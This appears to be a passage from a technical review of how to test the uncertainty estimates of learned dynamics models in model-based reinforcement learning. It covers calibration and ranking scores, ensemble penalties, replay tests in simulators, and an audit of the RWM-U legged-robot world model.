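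Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ noticeably on the same data. Singh measured a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 over the first prediction step of 20 test trajectories. A few trajectories with very large errors can produce such a gap, because they dominate Pearson's correlation, while Spearman's uses only their ranks.

A method with a cut-off needs to pick out large errors, so the evaluator can treat u as an alarm. After defining an error size that counts as large, one lowers the alarm threshold step by step and plots the share of large errors caught against the share of small errors that raise a false alarm. This is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it is

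AUC = P(u₁ > u₀) + ½ P(u₁ = u₀),

where u₁ comes from a random transition with a large error and u₀ from a random one with a small error. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The result depends on what counts as large, so the report has to state that definition.

The area under the curve averages over all thresholds, but an agent uses only one, so the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to actual use. In Khan and Šiljak (2026), *Nothing to Disagree About*, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead in ordinary conditions. The authors set an alarm on this disagreement to go off in 5% of normal rollouts. When they made the simulated floor slippery, the model's physical error was multiplied by 2.79, but the alarm went off in only 2% of rollouts. A good ranking score on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee detection after the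 environment changes.

### Two models with opposite faults

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose half of all transitions are easy, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 5. Two models make the same mean predictions. Model A predicts a standard deviation of 2.44 for every transition. Model B predicts 1/3 for easy transitions and 5/3 for hard ones, a third of the true values. The last column multiplies B's standard deviations by 3, which makes them correct.

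| Score (target) | Model A | Model B | B times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at one deviation (68%) | 68% | 26% | 68% |
| Coverage at two deviations (95%) | 84% | 50% | 95% |
| Error-to-deviation ratio (0.80) | 0.98 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| KS distance (0) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Outlier rate (near 0) | 0.9% | 9.2% | near 0 |
| Negative log-likelihood (low) | 2.90 | 5.13 | 2.22 |
| CRPS (low) | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
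| Spearman correlation (high) | undefined | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pearson correlation (high) | undefined | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AUC for errors above 5 (high) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*Expected scores with unlimited test data.*

Model A passes the most common test, coverage at one deviation, even though its stated deviation is wrong on every transition. Its one-deviation intervals contain 98.5% of the true values on easy transitions and 37% on hard ones, which average to the 68% expected of a Gaussian. Coverage at two deviations reveals the problem, because a mixture of small and large errors has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Choosing a different constant would not fix the model. A deviation of 3 would bring the error-to-deviation ratio to 0.80, and one of 3.61 would give the best log-likelihood, but neither would fit the easy half or the hard half.

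Model B fails every calibration test but separates easy from hard transitions perfectly. Multiplying its stated uncertainty by 3, a simple form of recalibration, fixes its calibration completely. Without that correction, model A does better on both proper scores, even though it can't tell easy transitions from hard ones. The gap is small under CRPS but large under log-likelihood, which penalizes B's overconfidence heavily.

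The two scores can also rank the models differently. If B's deviations were half the true values instead of a third, its CRPS would be 1.83, better than A's, but its negative log-likelihood would be 3.03, worse than A's. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* warns that strictly proper scores all rank the true distribution first but may rank imperfect models differently.

Even the fully corrected model has a Spearman correlation of only 0.65, because individual errors are random and a hard transition sometimes produces a small error. No model could do better on these data, and Khan and Šiljak's 0.56 may be closer to the maximum possible on their own data than it looks. An evaluator can estimate this maximum under the model's own assumptions by drawing artificial errors from the stated distributions and recomputing the correlation.

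Ranking, overall calibration and calibration within groups therefore need separate reports. The third is most often missing, and Wang and colleagues warn that good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration in rare groups that matter for safety. Sorting transitions by stated uncertainty and checking coverage in each band helps with many models, but not with Model A, which puts every transition in the same band. The groups must then be defined by something outside the model, such as the pendulum's speed or whether a robot's foot is touching the ground. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the uncertainty in unfamiliar but harmless states with the uncertainty just before a safety violation.

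### Errors in several state variables at once

Most of these scores apply to one number at a time, but a robot's state may have dozens. Pooling or averaging over the state variables can hide intervals that are too narrow for one joint angle if those for another are too wide, so Kégl and colleagues recommend looking at each variable when something seems wrong.

Separate scores for each variable still do not detect dependence between them. Suppose a robot arm has two joints, the error in each angle has a standard deviation of 1, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. A model that predicts a standard deviation of 1 for each angle and treats the errors as independent passes every calibration test on either angle. But the hand's direction depends on the sum of the angles. The model implies a standard deviation of 1.41 for the error in that sum, while the actual standard deviation is 1.97.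 As a result, its 68% interval for the hand's direction contains the true direction only 53% of the time.

The standard Gaussian network treats state variables as independent, because it predicts one variance for each and no correlations. Kégl and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which this assumption leads to impossible states. Many simulators describe an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. A network that treats the two as independent produces pairs that break this rule, so they match no position a pendulum can be in. In their experiments on Acrobot, ignoring dependence did not harm the agent. They still prefer models that capture it, because engineers may distrust a simulator that breaks physical laws.

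Log-likelihood detects the problem if the evaluator computes it for the whole state vector and compares models. In the arm example, the independent model scores 2.84 and a model with the right correlation 1.67. For models that only produce samples, Gneiting and Raftery offer the energy score,

E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

which is CRPS with distances between vectors in place of distances between numbers. It too is strictly proper, but the variables need a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. A simpler check is to compute coverage for the quantity the task depends on, such as the direction of the hand.

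### Matching the score to the use

| Use of the uncertainty | What must be right | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling possible futures | The whole distribution, including dependence | Log-likelihood or energy score for the full state; CRPS and quantile histogram per variable |
| Penalty with a tuned weight | The same proportion to the error everywhere | Error-to-deviation ratio in each group, which should be equal but need not be 0.80; Spearman correlation |
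| Cut-off | The order of transitions near the threshold | AUC; detection rate at the chosen false-alarm rate |
| Sum over a rollout | The same scale at every step | Error-to-deviation ratio at each step |
| Exploration | The order of epistemic uncertainty | Spearman correlation with the error that remains after averaging out noise |
| Safety filter | Small probabilities near the limit | Coverage at the filter's own level, in states close to the limit |

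In a noisy environment, the raw prediction error includes the noise, so it is the wrong target for uncertainty estimates used in exploration. In a simulator, the evaluator can reduce the effect of noise by repeating the same action from the same state many times and comparing the predicted mean with the average outcome.

A safety filter needs the most data. If it allows a 1% risk, the evaluator must count how often the true value exceeds the stated 99% limit, rather than measure coverage at one or two standard deviations. With a calibrated model, we would expect two such cases among 200 transitions near the bearings' speed limit. A true risk of 10% would produce about 20 cases and be obvious, but a true risk of 2% would produce about four, which is too few to distinguish reliably from two.

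## Choosing the data on which to test

A test score applies only to the data on which the model was tested. The usual practice is to train on a random nine tenths of the recorded transitions and test on the remaining tenth, but this test is too easy for a dynamics model.

Suppose the pendulum's records come from a cautious controller that never swings it fast. Consecutive steps of one swing are nearly identical, so almost every transition in the random tenth has a close neighbour in the training data. Setting aside whole trials removes these near-duplicates, but the test data still contain no fast swings. In the pendulum experiment of Frauenknecht and colleagues, the records came from a single feedback controller and formed a spiral in the plane of angle and speed. The model's error was low near the spiral and grew further away. Another trial from the same controller would also lie near the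 spiral, so testing on it would miss the larger errors that a policy trained inside the model could encounter elsewhere.

A policy that maximizes predicted reward also favors actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 torque sequences that would all earn the same reward. The model's predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, and its predicted standard deviation is also 1. For a sequence picked at random, the model's 95% interval contains the true reward 95% of the time. But the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward. That prediction is too high by about 2.5 on average, and its interval contains the true reward only about 8% of the time.

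Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, looked for this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, by having a frozen model pick the best policy from pools of different sizes. On a simulated walker, the normalised gap between the chosen policy and the truly best one grew from 0.047 to 0.083 when the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies. On a simulated cheetah, where the model ranked policies almost perfectly, the gap shrank from 0.0011 to 0.0001. They then trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the frozen model. The average real return fell by 22 on the cheetah, where the original policies had ranged from 40 to 116, and by 28 on the walker, where they had ranged from 24 to 171. The model's predicted return did not rise on average, so an evaluator can't rely on suspiciously high predictions as a warning.

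### Three sources of test data

Held-out trials from the policy that collected the training data show whether the model has learned those data without memorising them. Testing on these trials takes little effort, and a model that fails needs no further testing. But they give little evidence of how the model will perform in the states a new policy will visit.

Data from other policies are closer to what the model will encounter when a policy is optimized against it. An evaluator might train the pendulum model on the cautious controller's records and test it on those of a more aggressive one. This requires a second set of records, which may not cover the situations where an optimizer would exploit the model's errors, because the second controller was not optimized against the model.

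The third source is a policy trained inside the model, which reaches the states where the agent will rely on the uncertainty estimate. Many of these states occur only in the model's predictions, so there is no record of what would follow them in the real environment. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator to find out what follows. They compared six uncertainty penalties on data from the second and third sources.

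### The six penalties

All six penalties use the same ensemble of N networks. For a given state and action, network i predicts a Gaussian pᵢ with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each state variable. Σᵢ is the diagonal matrix of these standard deviations, and μ* is the average of the means.

| Penalty | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖, the root of the summed squared entries | MOPO |
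| Max pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | MOReL |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log pᵢ(s′), with s′ drawn from one network | LOMPO, an offline method for camera images |
| Leave-one-out KL | KL(pᵢ ‖ p₋ᵢ), with i picked at random | A method that collects new data as it learns |
| Ensemble variance | (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ*² | The standard estimate for ensembles |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | The same |

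*The penalties compared by Lu and colleagues. In the ensemble variance, Σᵢ denotes a sum over the networks.*

In the leave-one-out penalty, p₋ᵢ is a single Gaussian that summarises the other networks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(pᵢ/p₋ᵢ) over draws from pᵢ. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The ensemble variance is the total variance from the opening section, written differently.

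The formulas can respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs. In the invented pendulum ensemble from the same section, the ensemble standard deviation rises from 0.21 at the familiar speed to 1.09 at the unfamiliar one, and the largest pairwise difference rises from 0.2 to 3.0. Max aleatoric stays at 0.2 because the predicted variances in that example don't change. The log-likelihood variance, evaluated at a next velocity of 1.0, rises from 0.004 to 133.

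The number of networks also matters. An extra network can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the two "max" penalties tend to grow with the ensemble. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and standard deviation changed least with ensemble size. They found no best number of networks, since adding more improved the correlation with error in some settings and worsened it in others. The results of a test with seven networks therefore don't carry over to an ensemble of twelve.

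### The transfer test and the replay test

For the transfer test, Lu and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets recorded from policies ranging in skill from random to expert. They trained a model on one dataset for a simulated robot, either the half-cheetah or Hopper, then measured the model's errors on the other datasets for the same robot.

For the replay test, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model from four random starting points for 500 iterations, without any penalty. They compared the return the model predicted for each policy with its return in the real task, and kept the five policies whose return the model overestimated most. They then used these policies to generate trajectories inside the model, and logged each penalty's value at every step. They loaded each imagined state into the MuJoCo physics simulator, applied the same action and recorded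 the next state. The squared distance between that state and the model's prediction is the true error of a single step, even if the imagined trajectory had already drifted far from any real one.

To load imagined states into MuJoCo, they had to supply the robot's displacement, which the model doesn't predict. They set it to zero and found that this did not affect the dynamics. They also had to clip state values to between −10 and 10, because the simulator could not process some very large ones. The most extreme imagined states, where the model may be at its worst, were therefore altered before the test.

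Five policies could all have exploited the same flaw, which would have made the test data repetitive. To check this on Hopper, 10,000 recorded and 10,000 imagined state-action pairs were projected onto a plane. The imagined pairs looked about as varied as the recorded ones. The two sets partly overlapped, but the imagined pairs also extended into regions with few recorded ones.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
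|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Max pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Max aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

*Spearman correlation between penalty and squared error, averaged over datasets and 12 seeds, from Lu and colleagues.*

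Four penalties rank errors fairly well, and the ensemble standard deviation is best or joint best in every column. Correlations for the leave-one-out KL are close to zero, except for 0.22 on replayed Hopper data. Lu and colleagues suggest that the leave-one-out KL performs worse because it was designed for much smaller amounts of data, and the log-likelihood variance because likelihoods are so sensitive.

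On the half-cheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 on transfer data to 0.61 on replayed data. An evaluator who ran only the transfer test would have expected better rankings than the agent gets when it exploits the model. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.79 on both, so the transfer test would have been a good guide there, but an evaluator would have had to run both tests to tell the two cases apart.

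Part of the drop may come from the test data rather than the penalties, because a correlation depends on how much the transitions vary in difficulty. In the invented example with easy and hard transitions, the corrected model had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 on the mixture, but on the easy transitions alone it would predict the same deviation every time and so could not rank them. If the exploiting half-cheetah policies stayed in states of similar difficulty, the correlation would fall even if the uncertainty estimates were equally good. Comparing penalties within one column is therefore safer than comparing across columns. Reporting the spread of errors in each test set would help readers judge how much of a drop comes from the test data.

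Lu and colleagues also correlated the penalties with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state on transfer data. For the ensemble standard deviation, the correlation was 0.93 on the half-cheetah and 0.89 on Hopper, higher than with squared error. These figures overstate how well the penalty tracks model error, because the penalty and the likelihood both depend on the model's predicted variance. Squared error does not, so it is the better target here.

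### Detecting the largest errors

On replayed rollouts, errors tended to come in spikes, after which the model often returned to accurate predictions. A cut-off has to catch those spikes, so Lu and colleagues labelled every step whose error exceeded the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile and tested how well each penalty detected the labelled steps. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the average precision. Precision is the share of flagged steps that do have large errors, and average precision averages this share over thresholds that catch more and more of the large errors.

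| Large errors to detect | AUC | Average precision | Average precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

*Detection by the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots, from Lu and colleagues. The chance column follows from the share of labelled steps.*

As the large errors become rarer, the AUC rises while the average precision falls by more than half. This is because the AUC compares one large error with one small error at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many small errors there are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps have large errors, and the uncertainties of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.93. A threshold that catches 50 of the large errors also raises about 180 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five is correct. A threshold that catches 80 raises about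 1,050 false alarms, and only 7% of alarms are correct.

An average precision of 0.25 is still 25 times what chance would give. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An agent that ends an imagined rollout early because of a false alarm loses only a little model-generated data, which is easy to replace, but a robot that stops moving at every alarm would make little progress on its task.

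### Distance from the data is a different test

Testing whether uncertainty estimates detect states far from the training data doesn't require the simulator, but it can give different results from testing whether they detect large errors. Lu and colleagues measured the distance from each imagined state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The ensemble standard deviation detected the most distant 10% of pairs with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the 10% with the largest errors. For the top 1%, the AUCs were closer, at 0.90 for distance and 0.93 for error.

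In one imagined Hopper rollout, the model's error did not track distance from the training data. At one point the error spiked even though the states closely resembled the training data. Later the predictions were accurate in states far from the data. A model that has learned how a leg moves may predict its motion correctly in positions it has never seen. A penalty that stays low in those positions correctly reflects the small error, but it would look overconfident if it were judged against distance. Lu and colleagues suggest that such unfamiliar but accurately predicted transitions may be part of why model-based methods succeed.

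Including the predicted next state may make distance a better guide to error. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, search the dataset for the recorded transition closest to an imagined one and use

u = log(‖(s, a, ŝ′) − nearest recorded transition‖ + 1),

where s is the state, a the action and ŝ′ the predicted next state. If a familiar push on the pendulum leads to an absurd predicted speed, a distance based on s and a alone is small, but this one is large. On D4RL data, Qiao and colleagues report more accurate uncertainty estimates than common ensemble methods give. Their result doesn't conflict with that of Lu and colleagues, who left the next state out of their distance. Either way, distance is an uncertainty estimate to put to the test, and the measured error is what to test it against.

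### Do the returns support the correlations?

Lu and colleagues then checked whether their findings led to better agents. One configuration used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, 20-step rollouts and an automatically tuned weight. It averaged 49.0 over 12 datasets, compared with 34.2 for MOPO, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. An automatic search over the penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. The search selected the ensemble variance or standard deviation on nine datasets and max aleatoric on the other three, so it never selected the two penalties with the weakest correlations.

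This agrees only broadly with the direct scores. Max pairwise difference correlated more strongly with error than max aleatoric did on the transfer data, yet the search never selected it. The ensemble variance is the square of the standard deviation and ranks errors almost as well, but it never achieved high returns on Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of a penalty's distribution may matter as much as its correlation with error. The search also changed the rollout length and the weight along with the penalty, so the gain can't be credited to better uncertainty estimates alone.

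One experiment also gives reason to doubt that these penalties raise return by avoiding model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduced the model error and every penalty of this kind to zero. If model error had been the main obstacle, the agents should have improved. Instead, the score of a leading penalty method fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on a medium-quality Hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on the corresponding walker dataset. On the half-cheetah it hardly changed, from 74.6 to 72.2.

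Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts, which start from recorded states and end after a few steps. Some states can appear only at the last step. The agent uses its estimate of their value to update earlier states but never corrects that estimate, so an overestimate spreads to the earlier states and the policy learns to seek out the overvalued ones. Uncertainty penalties tend to be large far from the data, where such states are more likely to lie, so they reduce these overestimates as a side effect. A penalty could therefore improve return while measuring model error poorly. This makes the returns reported by Lu and colleagues weak support for their correlations, which have to be judged on the measured errors.

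### What the replay test leaves out

The half-cheetah and Hopper simulators are deterministic, so the distance between distributions in MOPO's theory reduces to the distance between two states, which makes the squared error an appropriate target. If gusts of wind made the pendulum's motion random, the evaluator would need to replay each state and action many times and compare the model with the whole set of outcomes.

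Correlations also don't test the scale of the uncertainty. Lu and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, since agents multiply the penalty by a tuned weight anyway. But uncertainty estimates can rank errors well and still have the wrong scale, as in the robot model that Singh tested. The replay protocol could reveal this fault without more data, because it already gives the error and the predicted deviation for every step, which are all that coverage and the error-to-deviation ratio require.

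The exploiting policies were trained without a penalty, so they seek predicted reward even in states where the penalty would have been high. An agent trained with the penalty avoids those states and moves towards ones where the model is wrong but the penalty is low, which is where the uncertainty estimate fails worst. An evaluator should therefore also replay trajectories from the penalised policy, because good detection on the unpenalised trajectories doesn't guarantee good detection on these.

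### Testing on a robot that cannot be reset

The replay test needs a simulator that can start from any state. Nobody can place a running robot in mid-air with chosen joint speeds, and some imagined states are physically impossible. Four alternatives can partly replace the test.

The most direct test is to run the new policy on the robot and have the model predict each step from the state the robot has reached. This measures errors under the right policy, but only in states the robot reaches, not in those the model predicts. Safety stops also remove the most dangerous states from the test, so testers should report where a stop ended a run.

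An evaluator can also withhold some of the records, such as every pendulum trial that exceeds a certain speed, and train a second model on the rest. The withheld trials then provide unfamiliar states with known outcomes. This tests the method of estimating uncertainty rather than the final model, which is trained on all the data.

Some states can be reached by other means. An engineer can use a separate controller to spin the pendulum to a chosen speed and then apply the torque in question. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to a chosen point in text-based games by replaying the actions from the start. On a physical machine, small differences build up, so replaying works only for short sequences.

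The last substitute is a simulator of the robot. It allows the full replay test, but its physics differ from the real robot's. Running the same real trials through the simulator and the model shows how this difference compares with the model's errors. If the simulator's errors are as large as the model's, its "true" next states are of little use as a reference.

Each policy still needs fresh real trials. Ariq and Ahmad started different policies from identical states and compared the errors in the model's predicted returns over 500 steps. The average correlation between two policies' errors was 0.007 on the cheetah and 0.090 on the walker, so the model's error for one policy from a given start was almost useless for predicting its error for another.

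### Testing again after each policy update

As a policy learns, the states it visits change, so the relevant test data change too. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of models for robots and vehicles, observe that researchers usually measure uncertainty on held-out data from the training distribution. But a controller visits states because the model predicted they would be useful, and this feedback can make ordinary calibration fail. They recommend validating the model's confidence again after policy updates.

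Gao and colleagues show that confidence estimates can become less reliable when the world model is not updated during training. In ScienceWorld, a text-based environment of school science tasks, their world model predicts the result of each candidate action, and a separate network estimates the chance of success from that result. The gap between two actions' estimates serves as a measure of confidence in the preferred action. Late in training, the preferred action had the better real outcome in 88–93% of high-confidence comparisons when the world model kept learning, but in only 53–64%, not far above chance, when it was frozen at the start. The frozen model's accuracy on the states its policy visited also declined, while the updated model's held up. Only one run used the frozen model, and the estimate of success also differed between runs, but a large gap clearly no longer indicated the better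 action as reliably as it had at first.

The same problem arises when an agent is restricted to states where the model's uncertainty is low. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety filter keeps the agent in a region where that uncertainty is below a threshold, on the assumption that the model is accurate there. Each iteration refits the model to data collected inside the previous region and then draws a new region, so checking the true error in one region doesn't show how accurate the refitted model is in the next.

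Repeating the test takes almost no extra effort when the agent collects its own data, because each new trial comes from the latest policy and the model has not yet trained on it. The evaluator scores the model on each trial before adding it to the training data. A single trial gives a noisy score, so Gao and colleagues pool three iterations when they plot accuracy, though pooling too many would hide a recent decline.

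These trials can't show whether the model has lost accuracy in states the policy no longer visits, or whether it would detect a failure that has not happened yet. To check both, Wang, Cheng and colleagues propose running several rounds of data collection, model fitting and policy training, and testing against a fixed, held-out set of dynamics and failures.

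## Testing uncertainty over long rollouts

The replay test of Lu and colleagues measures error one step at a time, because the test restarts the simulator from every state the model predicted. But a policy learns from whole rollouts, and some methods run the model for 100 steps before returning to a recorded state. A model's uncertainty estimates can be right for every step and still badly understate how far its rollout has drifted from what the robot would really do.

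### How errors build up

In a rollout each prediction becomes the next input, so an error at one step affects everything the model predicts afterwards. Suppose a pendulum model makes a fresh Gaussian error in the speed at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dynamics multiply any error already present by a factor a. After h steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of

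0.1 · √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾).

Suppose also that the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, which is correct for that step alone. One step ahead, an interval of ±0.1 around the predicted speed contains the true speed 68% of the time. After 100 steps with a = 1, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1.0, and an interval of the same width contains the true speed only 8% of the time. If errors grow by 2% per step, as they might near the upright position, that figure drops to 2%. If errors shrink by 10% per step, it levels off at 34%.

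In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured this growth in models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh ran two copies of a model from almost identical internal states under the same commands and recorded how fast they moved apart. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, which more than triples a small error in two seconds. In models trained on eight steps of their own predictions, the gap shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, which more than halves the error in the same time.

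A one-step test would have favoured the models that did worse over long rollouts. The models trained to predict one step ahead had 14% less error than the others at the first step, but 2.6 times as much over 100 steps and 5.4 times as much over 368.

### Measuring coverage at each horizon

For a long-rollout test, the evaluator takes a recorded trajectory that the model did not train on and gives the model its first few states. From then on the model receives only the recorded actions, and its own predictions take the place of the states. The actions have to be the recorded ones, since the recording shows what followed those actions and no others. At each step the evaluator compares the recorded state with the prediction and its stated uncertainty. (A model that rolls forward in learned features first needs a way to read physical states out of them.)

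Testing a model that makes random draws, like PETS, requires many rollouts from the same starting state. With 100 rollouts, the evaluator can take the middle 68 values of each state variable at each step and check whether the recorded value falls within their range. Each rollout must continue from its own earlier draws, because drawing afresh around a shared average at every step would show only the uncertainty of the latest step.

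For a model that outputs a mean and a spread, Singh computes coverage up to a given horizon by pooling all trajectories, state variables and steps up to that point. High coverage at early steps can therefore hide low coverage at later ones. If coverage were 68% for 50 steps and zero for the next 50, pooled coverage over the 100 steps would still be 34%. Also reporting coverage at each step would show the drop.

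### RWM-U and its recordings

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* reports the most detailed test of this kind, on a model called RWM-U. The model takes the last 32 states and joint commands as input to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Five small output networks, called heads, then each predict the next state. Their average becomes the next input, and their disagreement, multiplied by a weight λ, is the reward penalty. The policy is trained on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

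On a real ANYmal D robot, the best policy trained with this method scored 0.91 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.88 for one trained without a learned model in a carefully tuned simulator. RWM-U's designers also claim that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", and that each head's predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. Their direct evidence is a plot of error and uncertainty along a rollout, and they report no correlation or coverage rate.

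Singh tested these claims on the released model and also rebuilt it from the papers and code. Before any training, the rebuilt model gave the same outputs, losses and gradients as the original, so later differences could not come from a mistake in the copy. The comparison also showed that the code computes the penalty as a standard deviation, although the paper defines it as a variance. The first author confirmed that the standard deviation was intended. Doubling the disagreement doubles a penalty based on the standard deviation but quadruples one based on the variance.

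The released data contain 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, split into ten episodes of 20 seconds. The robot never falls. Each state has 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. A test trajectory is 400 steps long, with 32 given to the model as input and 368 to predict, so each episode yields two trajectories that don't overlap, for a total of 20.

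The recording does not mark where episodes end, so the released code accepted 352 training windows (out of 9,961) that joined the end of one episode to the start of the next. Singh found the breaks from ten rows in which every joint speed and every command is exactly zero. These ten rows also show that each row in the file holds the command that led to its state, which revealed that the released evaluation code fed every command to the model one step late. This mistake raised the measured error by 55% at one step and by 37% over 32 steps, and an evaluator could easily have blamed the increase on the model.

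### Good ranking, poor coverage

With the timing corrected, the disagreement of the released model was far too small at every horizon.

| Score (target) | 1 step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at one deviation (68%) | 16% | 10% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Coverage at two deviations (95%) | 30% | 20% | 14% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Error-to-deviation ratio (0.80) | 8.3 | 15.1 | 22.6 | 33.4 | 34.4 |

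*Disagreement between the heads of the released RWM-U model on 20 trajectories, from Singh. Each figure covers all steps up to the horizon.*

Reaching 68% coverage would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. The shortfall keeps growing after 100 steps, but the error-to-deviation ratio hardly changes, so an evaluator who looked only at that ratio might miss the growth.

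Disagreement did much better at ranking errors. Over 100 steps, its Spearman correlation with the error was 0.90. But errors tend to grow along any rollout, so even a counter that goes up by one at each step will correlate with them. Singh therefore compared disagreement with such a counter, and disagreement ranked errors better at every horizon from eight steps on. The correlation fell to 0.42 after Singh removed the effects of step number and rollout, but what remained can't come from time alone or from some rollouts being harder than others.

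The size of the predicted change from one state to the next is another signal that needs no ensemble. Over 100 steps on 70 shorter stretches of data, the correlation with error was 0.28 higher for disagreement than for this signal. On the 20 long trajectories, the pre-registered comparison at 368 steps was inconclusive, although disagreement did better in an exploratory comparison of ranks.

Even a good ranking may not show when to intervene during a rollout. In the follow-up, Singh restarted models from the true state a limited number of times per rollout. For every number of restarts tried, restarting when the rescaled disagreement was high left more error over 368 steps than restarting equally often at regular intervals.

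### Why one penalty weight can't correct a growing shortfall

No single λ can correct the disagreement at every step, because the factor by which it is too small grows over the rollout. Suppose a user wants the penalty λu to match the typical distance between the imagined state and the true one. This takes a weight of 6.6 at the first step and 31 over 100 steps. A weight of 6.6 therefore gives only about a fifth of the intended penalty over 100 steps, while a weight of 31 makes the penalty at the first step almost five times too large. A policy trained with the smaller weight could collect reward late in the rollout, where the model is least accurate, with too small a penalty.

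The correction that disagreement needs grows 4.7-fold over the length of a rollout, and tests of the penalty weight λ suggest that a factor of this size matters. In the RWM-U experiments, a weight of 1 gave good walking. With weights of 0.5 or less, policies exploited the model's errors and failed on the real dynamics, and with weights of 2 or more, the robots stood still or barely moved. The weights that worked therefore lay within a fourfold range. This comparison is only suggestive, because a single weight did produce walking robots with this same penalty.

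The penalty should arguably be judged less strictly, because in MOPO's theory u has to bound only the error of one step from the imagined state, and the agent receives a new penalty at every step. Singh accepts this reading and does not count the growing ratio as a failure to bound one-step error. But disagreement already fails to bound the error at the first step, where the input is a true state and no error has accumulated. The growing ratio is evidence against the separate claim that uncertainty is propagated over long horizons.

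In one of Singh's checks, correcting the disagreement at each horizon did not change the order of the cumulative penalties, which suggests that the harm may be limited. The size of the penalties also matters, though, because the policy is trained to balance them against reward.

### Heads that share most of their network

Part of the shortfall comes from the model's design. All five heads take their input from the same recurrent network, and they share 89% of the parameters used for any one prediction. If the shared network represents a foot's contact with the ground incorrectly, every head receives the same error. The heads' predictions can still differ because each head processes the network's output differently, but those differences can't reflect information missing from that output.

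Singh also trained five complete models separately and used them as an ensemble. On four unseen trajectories, the ensemble's error-to-deviation ratio over 100 steps was half that of a five-headed model. In a repeat on 20 trajectories, it was lower by a factor of 1.8. Sharing parameters between heads may not explain the whole difference, because the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh matched the sizes, the ratio again improved by a factor of about 1.8, but that test used only four trajectories, too few to confirm the improvement.

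Separate training did not remove the shortfall at the first step either. The squared error there was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied for Singh's five-headed models and 2.6 times for the separately trained ones. The remaining shortfall may come from what Abbas and colleagues call model inadequacy, errors that all members share because none can represent the dynamics accurately.

### Averaging at every step, or separate rollouts

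The released evaluation feeds the average prediction back to all five heads, which erases their disagreement at every step. In a small invented example, five models of a pendulum make constant speed errors of −0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 per step, and the pendulum neither amplifies nor damps these errors. The average error and the standard deviation between the models are both 0.02, so after one step the disagreement matches the average error.

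If all five models restart from their average prediction at every step, the rollout is off by 2.0 after 100 steps, but the standard deviation between their predictions is still 0.02. If each model continues from its own prediction, their speeds are off by −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 after 100 steps. The average is still off by 2.0, but the standard deviation is now also 2.0.

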